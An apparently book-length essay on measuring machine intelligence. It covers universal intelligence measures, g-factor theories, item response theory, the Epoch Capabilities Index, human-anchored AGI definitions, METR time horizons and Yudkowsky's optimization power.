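A standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity against this worry is that any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translating program, so switching machines never changes K by more than the translator's length, however long the string. But in the example, changes of at most two bits in program length were enough to reverse the ranking, and a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

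Eight years later Hutter himself helped to show how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable routine, however foolish, they describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They show that some valid weights make AIXI almost certain at the start that it is in this environment. If AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure, following the routine never changes that, because it sees exactly what a normal environment would produce. Departing from the routine could gain it at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward, so it keeps to the routine for as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so.

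An agent that only predicts doesn't get stuck in this way, because it sees the outcome whatever it predicts. A bad choice of machine causes it to make only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that acts may never see what another action would have led to, so a bad starting belief can last forever. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" because changing the machine that sets the weights can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and can bring any computable routine's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the routine is to press the same button forever.

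They also prove that every agent is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning no other agent does at least as well in all of them and better in some. This is because if two agents ever act differently after the same history, then for each of them some computable environment produces that history and then rewards only that agent. Inclusion therefore never ranks one agent above another here, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

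These machines are arguably contrived. Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes all agents equal over a fixed lifetime, but they admit that the machine it needs is unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than that lifetime. Excluding unnatural machines, however, requires a test of naturalness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but notes that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

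Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, define the reference machine relative to an observer instead of looking for one that is simple in an absolute sense. The machine has access to everything the observer already has, such as stored files, software and the web, which they call the observer's information vantage point. A short program is then one that is short given all that. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than the ideal one built on this machine only if its code contains information about the data that the observer lacked. This is a good answer for someone deciding how to predict, because nobody can be blamed for lacking information they had no way to get. It helps less in comparing two minds, because each has its own vantage point and the person comparing them still has to pick one. The theorem is also about prediction, where the choice of machine was already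 less of a problem.

### Tests that a computer can run

Nobody can compute K, so a usable test needs a rougher substitute. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments as random programs, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a test from the measure, and noted that this is not straightforward because the measure can be computed only in the limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had proposed an "anytime" test, which can be stopped at any point to give an estimate and gives better estimates the longer it runs. They had to choose a finite sample of environments, find a computable substitute for K, account for time, and decide how to combine the rewards. Their test also adapts to the agent by moving towards environments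 of suitable complexity.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department. Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells that the player could move between. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them. The player could see everything but didn't know which character was which. A test took 350 moves, or about 20 minutes for a person. The researchers used neutral symbols so that people couldn't identify Evil by its appearance.

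On a scale from −1 to 1, where a player moving at random would average 0, the humans averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. If there were no real difference between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Both scored lower as the patterns became more complex, and this correlation was stronger for Q-learning.

The comparison favoured the program somewhat. The researchers had chosen the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions. They had also simplified the environments so much that Good and Evil never reacted to the player. The study found no difference, but with only twenty people it could have missed one.

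Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test therefore fails to reflect the real difference between it and a university lecturer. They mostly blamed the weights, which favour very simple patterns and leave almost no room for rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments where an agent builds on what it has learned, deals with others and gets reactions to what it does. It is reasonable to distrust a test that gives similar scores to things one believes are very different. But they were correcting the universal weights to fit a ranking they already held, with humans near the top. The weights they asked for would be closer to a human-anchored definition, which sets its tasks or its scale by what humans can do.

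### Whether general intelligence exists

If every ranking depends on weights, it is unclear what general intelligence could mean. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions and that humans don't have general-purpose minds. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, expressed the same view on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

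Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, make the fullest case for his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that calling humans general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then observe that humans have it. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because we compare him with other humans, who are bad at it, but it is not hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They also argue that we don't notice most of our blind spots, because a mind that can't do something is poorly placed to see what it is missing. The number of possible tasks is also vast. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or a no to every combination of twenty yes-or-no facts, and a person would have to memorise about a million separate answers to learn a typical one.

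Hassabis accepts that, because there is no free lunch, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argues that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues take to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also notes that humans invented science, airliners and chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He finds it remarkable that Carlsen can play chess at all, even if he plays imperfectly.

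Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are approximately universal, real limits on time, memory and attention confine them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is correct, and a good objection to the part of Hassabis's argument that rests on Turing. In Turing's sense, a laptop with unlimited storage is as general as anything could be, whatever software it runs, so this kind of generality can't make one mind smarter than another.

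The sliver argument has a similar weakness. It treats all possible problems as equally important, which makes Carlsen, a chess program and a coin tie. Almost all of the 2^1,048,576 assignments have no pattern that any mind could use, so failing to learn them doesn't make humans narrower than anything else. Chess is better evidence for LeCun, because a program does succeed at it where people fail. But chess programs are far narrower than people. To show that humans are specialised compared with another mind that could exist, it would take many such examples, preferably with one system doing well at all of them. Hassabis's evidence from history is likewise better than his evidence from Turing, because it concerns tasks that people actually learned and that evolution can't have prepared them for individually.

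Goldfeder and colleagues also use no free lunch against Legg and Hutter's measure. They say that an agent with finite energy can't do well over infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each task shrinks towards zero. That would be true if the tasks counted equally. But with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten tasks carry 99.9 per cent of the total, so an agent can ignore nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter's weights also have a finite total, so a finite number of environments carries almost all of it. This objection therefore fails, though the measure does have serious problems.

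Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can fill gaps where humans are incapable. They prefer to judge a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks. But calling some tasks "important" gives them more weight, and they don't say how to set the weights. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more generally that every notion of general learning depends on a distribution of tasks, whether or not anyone states it.

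General intelligence could still be real in a more modest sense. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats it as something that evolved in humans and that underlies the whole range of human achievement. This causal claim could be true of the tasks humans perform even if no mind is good at every possible task. Weights alone can't confirm or refute it. Testing it would require checking whether people who do well at some of those tasks also tend to do well at the others.

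## Building a common scale from test results

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman made this check on schoolchildren. Those who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others and at simple sensory tasks, such as telling two musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests given to large, varied groups of people. Any two tests in the set correlate positively, meaning that people who score above average on one tend to score above average on the other.

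These correlations allow inclusion to rank more pairs of people. It ranks only one pair in 512 when ten skills vary independently. Suppose instead that every two skills correlate at 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and that scores follow a bell curve. The chance that inclusion ranks two people on n skills is then 2/(n+1), or 2 in 11 for ten skills. Most pairs remain unranked, but a single number might capture a good part of the difference between them.

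### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman's own explanation was a general factor, which he called g. In his model, a person's score on each test depends on g and on something specific to that test. A test's loading is the correlation between its scores and g, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42. The four loadings determine all six correlations between the tests, so real data can contradict the model.

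Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, later showed that the same pattern can arise without a general factor. Suppose every mind has 100 small processes whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and each test score is the sum of the strengths of a random selection of them. If one test draws on 81 processes and another on 64, they will share about 52 on average. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or about 0.72. If two more tests draw on 49 and 36 processes, the six correlations among the four tests will on average match those in the last paragraph.

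Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out independent and then strengthen one another. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, and a child who knows more words finds other things easier to remember. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ability's final level equals its own independent potential plus a fraction m of the other's final level. If the two potentials vary equally, the abilities correlate at 2m/(1+m²), which is 0.8 when m is one half. On this account, a general factor results from abilities developing together, so it can't be the cause of their development.

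Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's account but replaces his random selection with a definite structure. Each test needs some processes that handle one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Most tests also need some executive processes from a limited set, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. Someone who is weak in these will do badly on many tests, because skill with words or shapes can't make up for that weakness. In this theory, g summarizes the overlap and doesn't cause anything.

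Each of these explanations can produce the same table of correlations, so the table can't show which is right. Changing one ability and measuring the others would help more. If abilities reinforce one another, years of vocabulary training should eventually raise children's other abilities too. If g causes the correlations, the training should improve only vocabulary, unless it also changes g. If the tests draw on overlapping processes, scores should rise only on tests that use whatever the training strengthened. Such experiments are slow, and a failure to find gains may only mean that the training was too weak.

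Whichever explanation is right, g describes how people differ. An ability that everyone in the sample had to the same degree would add nothing to the correlations, however much brainpower it took. For example, nearly every adult can follow a simple story and dogs can't, but g barely reflects this ability because adults differ so little in it. So finding g in humans doesn't provide a scale for comparing humans with dogs or programs.

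### Ability and difficulty on one line

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, does provide a way to build such a scale. It infers a latent ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers, using the formula

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

P is the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The slope a, which is positive, measures how sharply the question separates test-takers whose ability is just above its difficulty from those whose ability is just below it. When a is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit everyone's results.

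This procedure doesn't require a best mind as a reference point. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The size of the unit is arbitrary too. An ability of 3 therefore has meaning only in relation to the difficulty of some questions or the ability of other test-takers.

The method can also compare people who never answered the same question. Suppose a is 1 throughout. Xavier takes only an easy test and gets 50 per cent, and Yasmin takes only a hard test and gets 73 per cent. Zoe takes both and gets 88 per cent on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. Zoe's ability is then 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test is 2 units harder. Xavier's ability equals the easy test's difficulty and Yasmin's is 1 unit above the hard test's, so she is 3 units above him.

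This result relies on the strong assumption that P rises with ability on every question, so the test-taker with more ability must have the better chance on all of them. This amounts to assuming that inclusion ranks everybody, at least in terms of chances. If each of two people reliably solves problems that the other can't, the formula treats their successes as luck and still gives each of them a number. One can detect this by checking the predictions question by question, but not from the number alone.

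We can trust the order of points on the scale more than the distances between them. If a is 1 and we replace every ability and difficulty x with e^x, the formula becomes P = ability/(ability + difficulty) and makes the same predictions. But abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress that looked steady now appears to accelerate. Item response theory picks one scale by choosing a convenient curve, so it doesn't solve Chalmers's problem with rescaled measures.

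A test can also be too easy to measure someone. Suppose a test has three questions of difficulty 0, 1 and 2, each with a slope of 1. A person of ability 1 has chances of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 of answering them correctly, and so gets 1.5 right on average. A person of ability 6 averages 2.97 and a person of ability 8 averages 3.00. They get full marks 97 per cent and 99.6 per cent of the time, so a perfect score barely helps to tell them apart. The test is better at distinguishing people of ability 1 and 3, who are also two units apart, because theezperson of ability 3 averages 2.6 right answers, about one more than the person of ability 1. Adding a question of difficulty 7 would help to tell the two stronger people apart, because the person of ability 6 has a 27 per cent chance of answering it correctly and the person of ability 8 has a 73 per cent chance.

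### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to AI models. Most of the researchers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The models are the test-takers, and whole benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) replace single questions. P becomes the model's average score on the benchmark.

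They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these had too few results to link them to the rest. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The calculation used no release dates or figures for computing power, yet the highest capability among available models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 a year.

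Epoch publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch now calculates a range of plausible values for each model and scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The same page compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steeper slope.

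These are some of the values that Epoch AI calculated from its data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-tuned-alpha-7b | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

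The intervals for the last two models overlap almost completely, so the data don't show which is better. The interval for the first is 39 points wide because a model that fails nearly everything is as hard to place as one that passes nearly everything. Epoch also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

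By 16 September, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But on software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics. So neither model ranks above the other by inclusion, and Astra's overall lead depends on the mix of benchmarks. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are level on the index.

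Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. They also note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. The comparison of the human with the dog had the same weakness. Epoch AI has since tried to reduce this arbitrariness by choosing diverse, economically valuable benchmarks, but people can reasonably disagree about which ones those are. Epoch said in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it planned to let users choose their own subset.

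Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score may also shift slightly when new results come in for other models, because each update refits everything together. It adds that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A chess program, for example, would probably do badly on the index even if it could take the tests.

### A general factor among language models

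The index is a good summary only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do better than average on the rest. Several studies have looked for a general factor among language models, and most have found a large one.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), one of the first attempts, used factor analysis, a statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work and is used to find a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlations. It found more than one factor, including separate ones for reasoning and for modelling language. Ilić and Gignac then studied 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found that the tests correlated at 0.73 on average and that a general factor accounted for 65.6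 per cent of the variation in scores.

Later studies found even larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but it used only five benchmarks and calculated some correlations from as few as five models. Even in that study, HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04.

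These results support using one number to predict scores on similar benchmarks, but they are much weaker evidence of what the number measures. In a school with pupils of all ages, shoe size correlates with arithmetic scores because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. A sample that mixes old and new language models has the same problem, since developers have made each generation larger and trained it better. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor reflects ability or achievement (what the model has already learned).

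The benchmarks may also resemble one another too closely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its 75 per cent figure partly as a criticism of current testing, because many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. High correlations between very different tasks would answer this criticism, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* did report in January 2026 that scores correlate well even across domains. But all of these domains consist of tasks that a computer can present and score, so the results don't imply that a high-scoring model would be good at calming a frightened child.

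The dispute between Spearman and Thomson therefore comes up again with machines, but it should be easier to settle there because researchers can run experiments that nobody can run on children. They can train a model on mathematics alone and see whether it improves at anything else, or train many copies that differ in only one respect.

### Scales anchored to people

The index doesn't include any people, so a score of 166 doesn't show whether a model is better than a human at anything. Human-anchored definitions compare models with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. It scores each system from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI.

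Hendrycks and colleagues chose the abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of a century of factor analysis on human test scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three levels: general intelligence at the top, sixteen broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The AGI definition keeps ten domains, each worth a tenth of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored a little over 25 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent, and both did very badly at storing long-term memories.

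The human theory includes smell, touch and bodily movement among its broad abilities, but the AGI score leaves them out. That makes sense for software without a body, though it also excludes smell, which is what dogs are best at. Three of the score's ten domains cover memory, and only one covers reasoning. Because the domains are added together, a system that could never store a new memory might still reach 90 per cent, which would overstate how close it is to a well-educated adult.

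*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly because it draws on a long history of test construction and names a specific group of people as its standard. But the paper separates the theory of human abilities, which nobody designed to judge AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. People who were already thinking about AI made those decisions, and the paper says they should disclose them. This seems right, because factor analysis can show which abilities tend to vary together in humans, but not how much each should count towards a machine's intelligence.

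*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that also describes what AI systems can do in relation to human abilities. Its co-author Shane Legg had proposed a measure with Hutter nineteen years earlier that was defined without reference to humans. Endigest, a service that summarises engineering posts automatically, lists the framework's ten abilities as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of people, and find where each system falls in the human range.

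The two schemes set different standards. A well-educated adult will beat the typical member of a representative sample at many tasks, so a machine could be above average on DeepMind's scale and still fall short of the other definition. Their lists also differ. DeepMind's includes social cognition and metacognition, while the other lists mathematics and speed separately. DeepMind's framework came without a full set of tests, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) launched a public competition to build them.

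### Where each scale runs out

Both human-anchored schemes stop distinguishing between systems soon after those systems overtake people. A machine that meets the adult standard in all ten domains scores 100 per cent, and so does one that far exceeds it. DeepMind's comparison has no fixed maximum, but if a thousand people take a test and two machines beat them all, it shows only that both machines are above everyone in the sample. Evaluators could still compare the machines' raw scores, as long as neither had full marks, but the human range would not help them do so.

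A scale based on human working time lasts longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is close to item response theory, with human working time in place of difficulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model at that level has begun to succeed at nearly all of them, so METR can learn little from its few failures about how much further it could go, as with the candidates of ability 6 and 8.

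METR can add longer tasks, but people have to do them to find out how long they take. Timing ten people on a month-long project takes ten person-months of skilled work, and some of them will give up. The method can't place a task on the scale if no human can finish it, even if a machine can.

Epoch's index, which it has called "saturation-proof", can keep rising after models reach full marks on any one benchmark, because harder benchmarks take over and the formula sets no maximum. But someone has to keep making harder benchmarks, and Epoch says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Ho and colleagues add that a new benchmark is hard to place on the scale while almost every model fails it, and that their method probably overestimates its difficulty. The scale is therefore least reliable at the top, where people most want to use it. Errors in the tests make this worse, since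 a wrong answer key can remove the few marks that would have distinguished one model from the next.

Converting one scale into the other doesn't avoid the problem. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Epoch says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon, so GPT-6 Astra's lead of 16 points over GPT-5 would multiply this by about nine, to more than a day. METR doesn't trust its measurements at that length, so nobody can yet check whether the relationship still holds. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive, and it assumes that the relationship holds much further beyond the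 range where it has been tested.

### A number above every human's

A latent ability above every human's is meaningful, unlike an IQ of 1600. A machine with that ability should have a better chance than any human of correctly answering each question the scale covers. To confirm this prediction, researchers would have to give people and machines the same tests, or tests linked through other test-takers, and check that a single scale fits both groups' results.

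People and machines may well not fit on one scale. Most people find it much harder to multiply two ten-digit numbers than to recognise a friend's face, but for decades computers could do the first easily and the second hardly at all. If the order of difficulty differs between the two groups, no single set of difficulties can describe both. The formula would still place a machine above every human if the machine did better on most questions, even though people would do better on some. Evaluators would have to report these exceptions along with the number, or use a separate scale for each field, as Epoch does for mathematics and software engineering.

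Where one line does fit, it can extend past the hardest question any human can answer. Suppose nobody can factor a certain enormous number, but one machine does and another fails. People can still mark both answers by multiplying the factors. With enough such questions, they can use the machines' successes and failures to work out how hard each question is and how far apart the machines are, just as Zoe's results linked two people who had taken different tests. People need a reliable way to mark the answers, and some of the questions have to be hard enough that the best machine gets them wrong, but no human has to be able to solve the questions or describe a mind that can solve them all.

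## Allowing for speed, knowledge and practice

A machine can score above every human because it thinks faster, has read more, or has practised the same kind of question a million times. Many people would say that none of these makes it smarter and that a smarter mind has something else, though in 1996 Hanson doubted that there was much else.

Hanson argued that anyone who sets speed and knowledge aside and still expects intelligence to explode must believe in "some special central quality" that has stayed fixed so far. If there is no such quality, he said, being able to rebuild the brain's hardware would bring one big jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns as people ran out of easy speed-ups. He added that if basic intelligence can improve in some other way, the improvements may be hard to find.

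### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do. The guide compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

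The collective form is new, since Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded groups. Leo and Pablo explain in *Collective superintelligence* that under the 2014 definition, a group qualifies if its overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.

Adding minds usually helps less than adding speed. According to the guide, someone who thinks and works ten times faster than normal will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately will find it only a bit sooner than one. One reader of the guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. If they are right, scientists may think as well as ever but face harder problems, so the fall in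 output per scientist doesn't by itself show that their thinking has declined.

Quality is the hardest of the three to define. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This description uses the word that needs explaining. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues more broadly that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence without properly discussing any definition.

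The guide's wording, about tasks that humans can't carry out in practice, is more promising. It has to mean tasks that humans can't finish within some limit, because a person with unlimited time and paper could work through any computer program by hand. But once there is a limit, quality starts to look like speed again.

But some gaps are too large for any realistic speed-up to close. Suppose one calculator multiplies two numbers by repeated addition and another uses long multiplication. For numbers with n digits, the first may need about 10^n additions, while the second needs about n² one-digit multiplications. With 20 digits, that is 100 billion billion steps against 400. Making the first calculator a million times faster lets it handle only six more digits in the same time. We can say that one mind exceeds another in quality if the speed-up needed to close the gap keeps growing as the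 problems get bigger. This definition compares two minds directly, so it doesn't need a superior one as a reference.

Hanson could easily reply that long multiplication is a piece of knowledge, and that the difference disappears if someone programs it into the first calculator. To find a quality that is neither speed nor knowledge, we would have to give two minds the same speed and the same lessons and see whether one still solves more. Sometimes one clearly would, since a dog can have as many lessons in long multiplication as a child and never learn it. So speed and present knowledge leave out at least how much a mind can learn from a given lesson. Hanson could still say that learning well means knowing how to learn, but then "knowledge" would cover nearly everything that people mean by intelligence.

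### Optimization power

Yudkowsky took a different approach in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post of 27 October 2008. He ignored how a mind works and asked how small a target it hits. To apply his measure, we list the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

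Suppose a machine has 10,240 possible settings, and an engineer chooses the tenth best. The share of settings at least as good as the chosen one is 10/10,240, or 1/1,024, which gives 10 bits. Each additional bit halves that share. We need to know what the engineer wants and what the settings do, but we don't need to imagine a better engineer.

Someone who knows nothing about the machine can do as well by trying settings at random and keeping the best. Finding one of the ten this way takes about 1,000 tries on average. A result of 10 bits may therefore come from insight or from blind testing. Hanson made a similar point in the comments, writing that it was not yet clear what distinguished this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals.

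Yudkowsky's post defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, rather than measuring intelligence by the bits alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later adopted this as a working definition, while acknowledging that it was imprecise. It reasoned that if two agents are equally able to get what they want but one needs far more resources, the other seems more intelligent.

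The number of bits has problems even before it is divided by anything. The first is that it depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to 10 centimetres, its owner wants them as big as possible, and it cuts one with a side of 9 centimetres. If all side lengths are equally likely, 10 per cent of tiles are at least as good, so the tile is worth 3.3 bits. If all areas are equally likely, 19 per cent are at least as good, so it is worth 2.4 bits. Yudkowsky's rule is to use the probabilities that outcomes would have if nothing were optimizing. That works for shuffled cards, but it is hard to say how likely a jet engine would be if nobody had designed one.

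A rare outcome can also be easy to produce. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which Yudkowsky posted two days later, a reader called Toby compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. Many more strings satisfy the second, so it counts as fewer bits, even though it is much harder and a beginner can write a program for the first in a minute. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for a mind that could only guess and be told whether it was right. He said we find it easy because we see the short program at once and don't notice the effort. This answer is consistent, but it means that optimization power measures how hard a target is to hit by blind guessing, not how much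 intelligence it takes to hit it.

### Deciding what an agent wants

The number of bits also depends on the agent's preferences. Suppose two people each put the same ten books on a shelf in alphabetical order. One wanted exactly that order, which is one of 3,628,800, so her result is worth almost 22 bits. The other only wanted the atlas to come first, which happens in a tenth of all orders, so his is worth 3.3 bits.

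If we can choose an agent's preferences after seeing what it did, anything can look like a powerful optimizer. A coin tossed 30 times has achieved 30 bits of optimization if we suppose its goal was the exact jumbled sequence that came up. Yudkowsky's answer is that describing an agent's goal and power should make the total description of events shorter. Stating the coin's supposed goal takes 30 bits and only lets us predict the 30 tosses, so the total description gets no shorter. With a good chess player, the short statement "it wants to win" helps us predict the results of hundreds of games, even though we can't predict the individual moves.

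This answer works mostly for agents with simple goals and many chances to pursue them, and less well for odd cases. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko described a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever, as an example of something that isn't maximizing anything. Another reader replied that perhaps it values alternating between A and B. Roko objected that if preferences can apply to whole histories, every agent trivially maximizes something. The message-length test rules out this goal too, because "it alternates" is as short as "it wants to alternate" and predicts just as much.

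Another reader of Yudkowsky's original post pointed out a problem with using bits as evidence that an optimizer exists. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times.

### Dividing by resources

Hanson mainly objected to the division, which he said made little sense. He recommended what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs and features. It can be used to work out how much the output rises when any one input increases slightly.

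Blind search shows why he was right about division. It gets about 10 bits from 1,024 tries, or roughly one bit per hundred tries, and about 20 bits from 1,048,576 tries, or roughly one per 52,000. Dividing bits by tries therefore makes the same method look 512 times less intelligent when it runs for longer. When the number of tries is the only resource, it works better to subtract the bits that blind search would get from the same number of tries. A search that reaches 30 bits in 1,024 tries then scores about 20, and blind search always scores about zero.

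Yudkowsky's own example leads to the same conclusion. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. If each operation tested one option, blind search would get about 40 bits from a trillion operations and 41 from two trillion. The first mind would then have done no better than blind search, while the second would have done about 39 bits better.

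Dividing by time instead has the drawback of making intelligence proportional to clock speed. A reader who considered using bits per second noticed this in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion of the same post, and wrote that "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold". Hanson started from the same intuition.

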